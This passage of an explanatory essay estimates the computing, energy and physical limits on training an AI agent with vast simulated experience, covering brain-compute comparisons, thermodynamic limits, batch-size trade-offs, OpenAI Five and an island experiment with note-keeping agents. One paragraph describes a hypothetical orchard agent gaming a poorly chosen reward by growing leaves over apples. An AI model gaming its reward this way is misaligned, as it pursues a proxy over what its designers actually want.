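Another total that often comes up in discussions of how much computing it takes to produce intelligence is the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. Thirty-two years are about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. About 2,900 H100s could do that much in ten days.

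The lifetime figure counts the computation done by one brain between birth and its early thirties. It leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the newborn's brain, the brains of the parents and teachers who helped, and the world itself, which a child does not have to simulate. Any of these omissions could explain why the figure is a poor guide to what a machine needs. Grok 4's training used 500 times as much computation and produced a language model without the physical skills of a thirty-two-year-old.

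The other total covers evolution. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, estimated it at about 10⁴¹ FLOP in a 2020 draft report that used several such biological comparisons to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. Her figure counts the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and the populations they belonged to, from the first neurons to humans. Spread over a billion years, it comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, equal to about three billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

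This estimate could be far too high as a guide for engineers. Natural selection didn't specifically favor intelligence, and among enormous numbers of small animals it favored traits such as resistance to parasites. Engineers who select for intelligence directly might need only a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹.

The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out the environment, so a program that really repeated evolution would also need computing power to simulate oceans, weather and bodies. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, also raise the problem of selection effects. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if this happens on only one suitable planet in a trillion. If intelligence is that rare, a simulation of a single planet would almost certainly fail. They try to address this problem with evidence from the evolutionary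 record, such as abilities that evolved several times independently, since these are less likely to be flukes.

According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that it would take more than a century of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, to match evolution's computing. A rough check with Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP gives a similar result. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, so with constant budgets it would take about 80 years to get from Grok 4's training to that figure.

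The totals compare as follows.

| What it counts | FLOP | H100s to do it in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| One brain for 32 years | 10²⁴ | 2,900 |
| Grok 4's training | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 million |
| Reference case, one brain-scale agent | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 91 million |
| Reference case, village of a hundred | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 9.1 billion |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 290 quintillion |

The reference case is much closer to a human lifetime than to evolution, even though "millions of years of experience" sounds like evolution. It amounts to about 32,000 of the lifetimes in the table, and to one three-trillionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. Evolution works on whole populations at once, so if 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any time, they accumulated 100 billion years of experience in every million calendar years.

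## Limits set by energy, heat and the speed of light

Running 91 million H100s would take several times as much power as all the AI chips in use at the end of 2025. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that to 1.4 kilowatts. Globaia's figures for one xAI site work out to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The brain-scale agent would therefore draw about 128 gigawatts and use 31 terawatt-hours in ten days.

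| What the chips run | H100s | Power | Energy in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy | 9 | 13 kilowatts | 3 megawatt-hours |
| Robot model | 3.2 million | 4.5 gigawatts | 1.1 terawatt-hours |
| Brain-scale agent | 91 million | 128 gigawatts | 31 terawatt-hours |
| Brain-scale agent that learns once from everything | 365 million | 511 gigawatts | 123 terawatt-hours |
| Village of a hundred | 9.1 billion | 12,800 gigawatts | 3,070 terawatt-hours |

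The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at 1,037 megawatts, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling. The brain-scale agent would need a hundred such sites. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 drew about 22 gigawatts, a sixth of what the agent would need. The five largest sites Epoch AI expects by 2028 would total only 9.1 gigawatts before cooling.

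Newer chips do more computation per watt. According to *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power* (2025), a blog post that relays Epoch AI's estimates, Microsoft's Fairwater site will have the computing power of 5 million H100s. With 2,263 megawatts for the hardware and a fifth more for cooling, the site would use 0.54 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the brain-scale agent would draw about 50 gigawatts. The same calculation for xAI's Colossus 2, with a larger allowance for cooling, gives 86 gigawatts. Both results are rough because they combine estimates made a year apart.

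At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the run's 31 terawatt-hours of electricity would cost $3.1 billion, far less than the $2.3 trillion for the chips. The difficulty is delivering that much energy in ten days. Over a year, the same energy would require only 3.5 gigawatts, about as much as three New Carlisles.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 36.5 million brains draw 730 megawatts, less than the New Carlisle data center. If a brain's computation is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, H100s use about 175 times as much energy for the same work.

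### What ordinary chips could still gain

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much more energy-efficient today's kind of chip can get. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. Charging the wires accounts for much of the total. A 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 150 femtojoules, but fetching a single bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, over thirty times as much. The capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wire, which determines how much charge each signal needs, has hardly changed in fifteen years.

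Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency can still improve about 207-fold over the H100, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. The full gain would cut the brain-scale agent's power use to roughly 0.6 gigawatts, close to what the human brains would use. They cite an earlier analysis in which Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos found that GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, the improvement would take 21 years.

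Sources disagree about whether the wires set a lasting limit. *Brain Efficiency* argues that they do, because optical parts, which could carry signals with much less energy, are too bulky for the short distances on a chip, and superconducting wires are even less practical. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that such practical difficulties prove nothing about what future engineers could build. That reasoning is sound, but the reply doesn't present a working chip.

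### The cost of erasing a bit

A more durable limit comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information gives off a minimum amount of heat:

energy per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Erasing information produces heat, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so when a computer resets a bit, the information about its old value has to go somewhere. It normally ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) points out that ordinary processors discard as much as one bit per logic gate. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output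 of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the output doesn't show which.

Suppose, as a guess, that each FLOP erases 1,000 bits. The brain-scale agent's 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need at least 9 × 10¹⁰ joules, or about 25 megawatt-hours. This is roughly a millionth of the energy H100s would use, and it averages only 105 kilowatts over ten days. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip switches 30 to 3,000 transistors for an operation on 4-bit numbers, and 16-bit numbers might take sixteen times as many. Even at the high end, with 48,000 bits erased per FLOP, the minimum would be only 1.2 gigawatt-hours.

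A colder computer can give off less heat per bit. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculates that the minimum heat per bit is a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic background, than at room temperature. On Earth, cooling a computer this far saves no energy overall, because a refrigerator needs at least as much energy to pump the heat back up to room temperature as the cold saves.

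Carlsmith used Landauer's principle to set an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. On 20 watts, a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If matching the brain's work takes less than one FLOP per erased bit, which he and several experts thought very likely, then about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum applies only to erased bits, so a computer that erases nothing could in principle go below it. This approach is called *reversible computing*. Michael Frank, one of the people Carlsmith consulted, specialises in it, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020).

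A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate has three inputs, X, Y and Z. It passes X and Y through unchanged and flips Z only if both are 1. If Z starts at 0, the third output is X AND Y, the same result an ordinary AND gate gives, but X and Y are kept as well. Running the gate again on its outputs restores Z.

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run on reversible operations alone. The program saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to undo the intermediate results instead of erasing them. This takes more memory and more time. Lloyd compares the energy for each operation to an investment, since the machine draws it from a battery and returns it afterwards.

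Sandberg identifies two operations that must still use energy: correcting errors and taking in input from the outside world. Both are irreversible; error correction, for example, turns many possible faulty states into one correct state. Simulated experience largely avoids the need for outside input, because the simulated world is inside the computer and can also run backwards. Even if an agent discarded a billion bits of sensory data every simulated second, erasing a million years' worth would take 91 joules, about enough to lift a nine-kilogram suitcase by a metre.

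Reversible circuits save energy by running slowly. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives an example in which slowing the operations to 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat to a thousandth. Thirty-two times as many circuits would then do the original amount of work in the same time, and together give off about a thirtieth of the original heat. Reversible computing therefore suits simulating a million short lives much better than one long life, whose steps must run one after another.

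Lloyd says engineers have built reversible circuits that save a good deal of energy. Ho and colleagues leave such circuits out of their forecast because they would require a substantial redesign of today's chips.

### The quantum limit on speed

Energy also limits how fast a computer can go. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a physical system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change into a clearly distinguishable state, and Lloyd derives from this a limit for any computer:

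operations per second ≤ 2 × E ÷ (π × ħ)

ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If a computer could use all the energy in its mass, E = mc², one kilogram would perform up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Hans Bremermann's older limit, mass × c² ÷ Planck's constant, comes to about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. *Modified Planck units* (2017) objects that the limit ignores the processor's size and the time signals take to cross it.

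Neither limit is close to binding. The brain-scale agent needs 3.65 × 10²² FLOP/s. If each FLOP takes 1,000 logical operations, the Margolus-Levitin limit would allow a computer with the mass of one calcium atom to run the agent. Such a computer is not realistic. Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram machine at the limit would be a plasma at almost 600 million degrees. Correcting its errors alone would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun.

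He also considers ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, and calculates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a kilogram. The reference case would then need a few trillionths of a gram of matter, roughly the mass of a few bacteria. Such a computer would overheat long before it reached the quantum limit. Sandberg estimates that a cubic centimetre holding a trillion bits, all erased 10¹⁵ times a second, would give off 2.8 million watts and vaporise.

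Lloyd's limit is the same for serial and parallel computing. Dividing the energy among twice as many gates makes each gate half as fast, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

### One fast mind has to be small

The speed of light does distinguish between them. Thirty-six million agents that live at ordinary speed can sit in buildings on different continents, and none of them needs to notice. A single mind has to get signals from one part of itself to another, and the faster it runs, the longer the wait becomes in its own time:

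delay in the mind's own time = serial speed-up × distance ÷ speed of light

Light crosses a 100-metre hall in a third of a microsecond. A mind running at ten million times real time experiences that delay as 3.3 seconds. At 36.5 million times, the speed of the single million-year life, the delay is 12 seconds, so a question and its answer take 24 seconds to travel across the hall and back.

Sandberg estimates how large a mind can be before such delays slow it down. A human mind takes roughly a tenth of a second or more to act as a whole, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. A mind at human speed could therefore be wider than the Earth. The maximum width shrinks by the same factor as the mind speeds up. The table also gives the power one brain-scale agent would draw if it ran on H100s.

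| Serial speed-up | One life in ten days | Largest width | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 270 years | 3 kilometres | 35 megawatts |
| 1 million | 27,400 years | 30 metres | 3.5 gigawatts |
| 10 million | 274,000 years | 3 metres | 35 gigawatts |
| 36.5 million | 1 million years | 82 centimetres | 128 gigawatts |

The first row describes an ordinary data centre. The last row is impossible with today's chips because they don't fit. An H100's silicon covers 814 square millimetres, so 91 million chips would cover about ten football pitches. Stacked without gaps, at the usual thickness of three quarters of a millimetre, they would fill a cube almost four metres wide.

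Heat would be a worse problem. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* notes that a litre of water per second carries off 20 kilowatts while warming by about 5 degrees. Even if the water could warm by 50 degrees and pipe filled the machine's entire cross-section, the water would have to flow at more than a kilometre a second to remove 128 gigawatts from an 82-centimetre sphere.

Shrinking a machine generally makes it harder to cool, because heat is produced throughout its volume and has to leave through its surface or pipes that take up room. The only real solution is more efficient hardware. At 1,000 erased bits per FLOP and the Landauer minimum, the same sphere would give off 105 kilowatts, which about five litres of water a second could remove. Heat therefore doesn't rule out the single long life, but the hardware would have to be about a million times more efficient than an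 H100.

Sped-up minds also have to live close together to talk without long pauses. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* calculates that such a community could have 2.8 billion residents at 100,000 times real time, but only 280,000 at ten million times. By the same rule, about 21,000 could live close enough at 36.5 million times, so the village of a hundred would fit easily. However, the calculation allows 20 kilowatts per resident, whereas a mind running on H100s at ten million times real time would need 35 gigawatts.

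A larger mind could organise itself in layers, with small parts that react quickly on their own and a slower level that coordinates them. Sandberg points out that human brains already do this, with low-level systems handling most movement and perception before the conscious mind catches up. He thinks a slow top level needn't hurt performance much. But if the top level makes the long-term plans, such as which trees to plant in the orchard, the skill that most needs a long life develops at the slowest speed. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) considers the extreme case of a mind spread around a sun-like star, where signals take about ten minutes. If that mind ran at ten million times real time, it would experience about 190 years while waiting for each signal.

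### Neurons and transistors

People often argue that enormous serial speed-ups are possible by comparing computer hardware with neurons. An H100 GPU's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about 100 times a second, a ratio of 18 million. Signals in nerve fibres travel at up to 120 metres a second, at least 2.5 million times slower than light.

*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) goes further and states that computers process information up to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain. This figure seems to come from an error. The paper compares the speed of light with the speed of sound, but gives the speed of light as 3 × 10¹⁰ metres per second, which is a hundred times too high. The correct value gives a factor of about a million.

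If Anyone Builds It gives a more careful figure of 10,000, which allows a thousand transistor operations in sequence for each neural spike. It acknowledges that a circuit in which every neuron is simply on or off probably couldn't do a brain's work, and that such a circuit couldn't learn if its rules were hard-wired. It also leaves out the computation that decides whether a neuron fires, though it says it would be surprising if that took well over a thousand sequential steps.

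This argument is about what hardware could do in principle, and existing AI programs fall far short of that. Dreamer 4 barely keeps up with real time on one H100 and needs about 87 million clock cycles per frame, even though the chip's transistors are millions of times faster than neurons.

Computers have much faster switches than brains, but they aren't faster overall by the same factor, mainly because every synapse in a brain has its own machinery and all the synapses work at once. A chip has far fewer arithmetic units than a large network has parameters, so each unit has to process many parameters in sequence, and much of the time is spent fetching numbers from memory. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compared brains and computers by how fast they pass messages between their parts. By that measure, the brain was as fast as the supercomputers of the time or up to about ten times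 faster.

Engineers could give every parameter its own arithmetic unit. A comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the hardware this would take for a language model with 175 billion parameters. An H100 can do about 564,000 multiplications per clock tick, so the model would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s, or about 250 square metres. At an H100's power density, it would draw 217 megawatts.

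The silicon would measure 16 metres on each side if it were laid out flat as a square. Light travels 16 centimetres per tick, so a signal would need a hundred ticks to cross it. Stacking the silicon into a block about 60 centimetres wide would cut this to about four ticks, but the block would still have to shed 217 megawatts of heat. A human brain has about 600 to 6,000 times as many synapses as this model has parameters.

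## How simulated experience becomes skill

An agent learns from simulated experience only when a learning algorithm uses the record of that experience to change the agent's policy. Computers can simulate a million years in parallel, but the policy changes have to happen one after another because each one corrects the policy that the last one produced.

### One training cycle

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a training system that repeated four steps:

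1. A large number of ordinary processors ran games in which the policy played against itself or, in a fifth of the games, against its older versions. GPUs chose an action for each hero 7.5 times per second of play.
2. After every 256 decisions, or 34 seconds of play, each game sent its record to a separate pool of GPUs.
3. Each GPU in that pool (there were up to 1,536) drew 1,920 recorded decisions at random and calculated how to change the network to make the successful actions more likely. The GPUs then averaged their corrections and applied the result.
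4. After 32 of these updates, the system published the new version of the network, and the machines that played the games fetched it.

Each update took roughly two seconds and used a batch of one to three million decisions. At that pace, the 180 days of training amounted to almost eight million updates.

The team ran the games at half of real time because the processors could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. This slowed each game but slightly increased the total rate of play.

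### How large a batch is worth having

Running more copies of the simulation gives each update a larger batch, which averages out luck. Suppose a team wins a game only because its opponents walked into an ambush. From that game alone, the algorithm would strengthen everything the winners did, including their mistakes. Over a thousand games, most of the luck cancels out. Once the batch is large enough, though, the update is about as accurate as it can get, and a second batch of the same size would produce nearly the same update.

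McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. They start from the progress that a single update can make:

progress per update = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the corrections from individual examples differ from one another, relative to the size of the average correction. (In reinforcement learning, an example is one decision and what followed from it.) Over a whole training run, this leads to

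(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates that a run takes to reach a given level of skill, and E is the number of examples it processes. S_min is the smallest number of updates that could reach this level, however many examples each one used. E_min is the smallest number of examples that could do so, however many updates it took. No run can reach both minimums at once. The *critical batch size* is where the trade-off turns:

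critical batch size = E_min ÷ S_min

At this batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. McCandlish and colleagues predict that this batch size roughly equals the noise scale, which engineers can measure during training.

Suppose learning a skill takes at least 100,000 updates of half a second each, and there are enough machines to keep the update time constant as the batch grows.

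| Batch size | Updates | Training time | Examples, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 1.1 million | 6.4 days | 1.1 times |
| The critical size | 200,000 | 28 hours | 2 times |
| Ten times the critical size | 110,000 | 15 hours | 11 times |
| A hundred times the critical size | 101,000 | 14 hours | 101 times |

The 100,000 necessary updates take 14 hours no matter how many machines are used. Increasing the batch size from the critical batch size to a hundred times that halves the training time but uses fifty times as much experience.

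This is a problem for the reference case, which needs very large batches. Ten days have room for 1.7 million half-second updates. An agent that makes 50 decisions per simulated second makes 1.6 × 10¹⁵ decisions in a million years, so each update would have to use about 900 million of them. McCandlish and colleagues found that useful batch sizes range from tens of thousands of examples for recognising images to millions for playing Dota. If the critical size were three million, OpenAI Five's largest batch, the formula implies that a run with batches of that size would reach the same skill from about 6,600 years of experience, in twenty days instead of ten.

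More of the million years might be useful for learning a harder skill. McCandlish and colleagues expect the noise scale to be larger for more complex tasks, and they found that it grows as a system improves. Their formula also relies on simplifying assumptions and predicts the largest useful batch only to within an order of magnitude. Still, the critical size would have to be about 300 times larger than in this example before the reference case stopped wasting most of its experience. The builders could also split the copies among several hundred agents with different networks or rewards and keep the best one. That would be a sensible use of spare hardware, but no agent would learn from the whole million years.

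### What sets the length of an update

The half-second interval between updates is a choice, and a shorter one would fit more learning into ten days. One obstacle is that all the chips have to combine their corrections before the next update can start. Each correction contains one number per parameter. For the robot model with 7 billion parameters, that is 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and the usual method of averaging sends about twice that through every chip's network link. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, this takes 0.56 seconds. OpenAI Five's network had only 159 million parameters, so the same exchange would take 13 milliseconds.

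Engineers can shorten the exchange by dividing the model among the chips, so that each link carries only part of it, but they can't eliminate the delay in sending each message. If 91 million chips combine their numbers in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, they need 27 rounds to reach a single result and 27 more to send it back. Assuming five microseconds a round, which is a guess, this takes about a quarter of a millisecond. If the chips are in two buildings 1,000 kilometres apart, light in a glass fibre takes ten milliseconds to make the return trip, which limits them to at most 86 million exchanges in ten days. The buildings could exchange corrections less often, but then experience from one would take longer to improve the model in the other.

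OpenAI Five's training shows how the bottleneck moves from arithmetic to the speed of updates and the supply of game data. The training took about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 190 H100s could do in ten days at the rate assumed earlier. But to fit almost eight million updates into ten days, each would have to finish in a ninth of a second, and 18 times as many games would have to run at once to supply the data.

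*Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)

p is the share of the original time spent on the part being sped up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If simulation takes 95 per cent of the training time, an infinitely fast simulator makes training 20 times faster. If simulation takes a few per cent, as in the MuJoCo Playground runs, the same simulator makes almost no difference.

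### Two tests with more copies

*FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, in a simulator that reduces the world to a flat map and the robot to its outline. When the team raised the number of simulated copies from 64 to 1,024 on one RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, the simulator alone produced 3.9 to 8.2 times as much experience per second, depending on the robot. The complete training process, which they timed for one wheeled robot, handled only 1.69 times as much experience per second.

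For that robot, training with 64 copies ran at 72 per cent of the speed of the simulator alone, which suggests that simulation took roughly 72 per cent of the training time. The simulator then became 3.9 times faster, so Amdahl's law predicts training to become 2.2 times faster. The measured gain was only 1.69 times, perhaps because simulation and learning compete for the same GPU. This figure measures how fast the system processes experience, and the time it took to acquire the skill may have improved by less.

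The other test concerns how the copies divide up a batch. In *GGraph*, Rampuria, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to explore unknown floor plans by the shortest route, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. Every batch contained 16,384 decisions, but the team varied the number of copies. With 128 copies, each made 128 decisions in a row before the next update, and with 4,096 copies, each made four.

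Early in training, the policy improved fastest with 512 copies making 32 decisions each per update. It improved more slowly with 2,048 or 4,096 copies, even though each update used the same total number of decisions. With 4,096 copies, each robot takes only four steps per update, which barely gets it into a corridor and doesn't show whether the corridor leads anywhere. The algorithm has to rely on a second network's estimate of the reward still to come, and early in training that estimate is poor.

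A larger batch would have allowed both many copies and long runs, up to the critical size. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which adding more copies eventually stopped improving PPO's performance.

### Learning from old experience

PPO uses each batch for a few updates and then throws it away, because its calculations assume that the data came from the current policy or one very close to it. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from data collected by older versions of the policy. They store past experience in a memory called a replay buffer and draw random samples from it.

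Several recent algorithms, including FastTD3 and its relative FastSAC, combine a replay buffer with a thousand or more copies. These two can teach a simulated humanoid to walk in about 15 minutes on one consumer GPU. Wang and colleagues compared both with a newer algorithm, FastDSAC, in the same simulator on the same GPU. The wheeled robot needed an average of 48 seconds of training to reach 100 successes in a row with FastTD3, 32 with FastSAC and 17 with FastDSAC. Changing the algorithm cut this robot's training time by a factor of 2.9, a larger gain than the 1.69-fold increase in throughput from running 16 times as many copies.

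*FLASHSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that goes further in the same direction. It uses 1,024 copies and stores up to ten million decisions, but makes only two updates for every 1,024 new decisions. Each update draws 2,048 stored decisions, so the algorithm uses each decision about four times on average. Its networks have 2.5 million parameters, compared with about 0.2 million for FastTD3. Networks of that size tend to become unstable in off-policy learning, so the algorithm limits how large the networks' internal values can grow.

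On robots with simple bodies, such as an arm with a gripper, FlashSAC did only slightly better than PPO. On humanoids and five-fingered hands, it reached higher scores in less time, although PPO had four times as much experience and about three times as much computation. FlashSAC took 20 minutes to train a humanoid policy good enough to walk on a physical robot, while PPO took three hours. Training a policy that could climb stairs took four hours with FlashSAC and almost twenty with PPO.

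In the comparison with PPO, FlashSAC trained for 50 million decisions. At 50 decisions per simulated second, that is less than twelve days of experience, or 16 minutes for each of the 1,024 copies. The run made about 98,000 updates, close to the 100,000 in the example above, so the time it took depended heavily on how fast one GPU could make them in sequence.

Joshi and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about off-policy learning. They found that PPO and a similar method did better than an established off-policy algorithm, and they advised developers to care more about training time than the amount of experience, because more GPUs can always produce more experience. Their algorithms had to learn up to 50 tasks at once, so the results don't directly contradict FlashSAC's. The advice makes sense for a simulator that runs thousands of times faster than real time, but not for the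 lunar soil simulation, where a GPU produces experience more slowly than a physical arm would. Kim and colleagues expect slow simulation to become more common as robots learn with cameras and handle more complicated contacts.

### Forty-five thousand years of Dota

Games provide the largest totals of simulated experience so far. OpenAI says OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months, or 250 years for each of the 180 days it actually trained. OpenAI's paper on the system describes training on batches of about two million frames every two seconds. Over 180 days, that rate gives 66,000 years if a frame means one of the agent's decisions, or 16,000 if it means a frame of the game, so OpenAI's figure is at least the right order of magnitude.

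At 250 years a day, the system gathered experience about 91,000 times as fast as real time. Each game ran at half real-time speed, so roughly 180,000 games must have been running at once. Ten days at that rate would yield 2,500 years, a four-hundredth of the reference case.

A professional who has played eight hours a day for ten years has the equivalent of 3.3 years of continuous play. OpenAI Five had about 13,500 times as much. It beat the champions 2–0, but one match doesn't test many situations, so Berner and colleagues then opened it to the public, partly to find out whether creative opponents could exploit it. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 public games, though twenty-nine teams found ways to beat it. Against both the champions and the public, it played a reduced version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes, and fixed scripts decided which items to buy.

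The rules also changed during training, because the game's publisher kept releasing new versions. Each time, the team adapted the old network to the new version and trained it further instead of starting again. They switched to the version used in the championship match only eight days beforehand, which left time for about 2,000 more years of practice at the average rate.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II, had far less experience. DeepMind reported in 2019 that each agent had played up to 200 years in 14 days, an aggregate speed-up of about 5,200. Two hundred years is about 60 times the professional's 3.3 years. But AlphaStar had first learned to imitate recorded human games, so part of its skill came from human play. The two totals are not a sound basis for ranking the algorithms, because the games also differ.

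### Skills that take years to show results

A game of Dota lasts 45 minutes, so the policy soon gets a reward for winning or losing. But an agent that plants an apple tree waits three years for the first fruit. If it controls its body 50 times a second, it makes 4.7 billion decisions in that time.

Reinforcement learning usually gives a later reward less weight by multiplying it by a number slightly below 1, once for every decision in between. With 0.99, the value that Kim and colleagues use for Isaac Lab, a reward 20 seconds away keeps 0.004 per cent of its weight, and the apple harvest keeps effectively none. A number closer to 1 would give the harvest more weight, but the algorithm would then have to work out which of 4.7 billion decisions deserve credit for it, when nearly all of them were irrelevant.

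Designers have two common remedies. The first is to have a higher-level policy make one decision a day, such as whether to water or prune, and leave the movements to a lower-level policy. That reduces three years to about 1,100 decisions. The second is to give smaller rewards along the way. OpenAI Five earned points for collecting resources as well as for winning, and Berner and colleagues found these extra signals important for successful training. The team could choose useful signals because they knew the game well. A poorly chosen reward can teach the wrong behavior. An orchard agent rewarded for healthy leaves, for example, may learn to grow leaves at the expense of apples.

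Neither remedy shortens the three years. If an agent needs twenty rounds of planting, harvesting and changing its method, and each round takes four years, it needs 80 simulated years in sequence. More copies make the lesson from each round more reliable, but the next round still can't start until the harvest results are in. To fit 80 years into ten days, the simulation has to run at about 2,900 times real time. Each floating satellite ran at 134 times real time when 4,096 copies ran at once, and at that speed the twenty rounds would take seven months. At the Shadow Hand's 0.15 times, they would take more than 500 years.

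The learning algorithm can avoid part of the wait for delayed rewards. While some copies plant seedlings, others can start with three-year-old trees. The second group learns to estimate the value of a three-year-old orchard, and the first group uses that estimate as its reward instead of waiting for the fruit. With enough groups, each covering one year, what is learned about the fortieth year can inform decisions in the first.

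Estimates built on other estimates inherit their errors, though. Kim and colleagues describe this as the main cause of instability in off-policy learning, where the network trains towards targets that depend on its own predictions, so one mistake spreads to the states that lead up to it. They had to redesign their network to control such errors in tasks that last seconds or minutes, and a task lasting forty years would have far more steps for errors to spread through.

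Starting points are also hard to obtain. Simulating the forty years that lead up to an old orchard takes the serial time the method was supposed to save. A designer can make up a plausible old orchard instead, but if its soil is too good, every earlier estimate will be too optimistic.

Merging the copies' updates doesn't replace decades of experience, since no copy's one-year life includes both a decision and its result decades later. Shared records could help if the copies lived through successive years in the same orchard and each left notes for the next. But the copies would then have to run one after another, like the years of a single agent's life.

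### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT tested how much an agent can learn through such notes. They gave the AI coding assistant Claude Code a body on a small simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The assistant received every object's position as text and could move, jump, and pick up, place and throw objects. Its instructions described it as curious but gave it no task.

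Thirteen such agents each spent thirty hours of real time there. Every hour, the program restored the island to its original state and cleared the agent's working context. Only the agent's own files survived, including a log of events and a document for general knowledge. The underlying network never changed, so whatever an agent learned had to be in those files.

The agents built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and ran small experiments. Almost all discovered that throwing the rock hard creates more cubes, a rule the designers had hidden for them to find. Six found that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known the simulator allowed.

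Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent an hour for each of four tasks, and did the same with thirteen fresh copies whose files were empty. The experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the fresh ones. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with only two of the fresh agents. Only three experienced agents failed to throw a block from the ground onto the highest point, while more than half of the fresh agents failed. The two groups did about equally well at the fourth task, building the tallest possible tower, perhaps because an hour is enough to learn it from scratch.

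The team tested whether the agents' performance depended on their notes by deleting single pieces of knowledge. Without any mention of the rock trick, one agent built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Another agent, without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had written down that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted this false belief from its notes, the agent built taller towers. Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could share what they find, since different agents tend to make different errors. They didn't test this, and a shared file could spread one agent's false belief to all the others.

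The comparison between thirty hours and 45,000 years favors the island agents, because their language model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and could reason about physics before they started. It also shows how much prior knowledge can reduce the need for practice. The agents could build up knowledge over the thirty hours, but because of the hourly reset, they never saw a consequence that took longer than an hour to appear.

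### Fewer years for the same skill

The experience needed to learn a skill has fallen sharply where researchers have tried to reduce it. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set of Atari games. It needed almost 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at 60 frames a second. Two years later, Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind passed the same benchmark with 390 million frames, or 75 days. The EfficientZero algorithm had already exceeded the typical human score after two hours of play per game, though on an easier set of 26 games.

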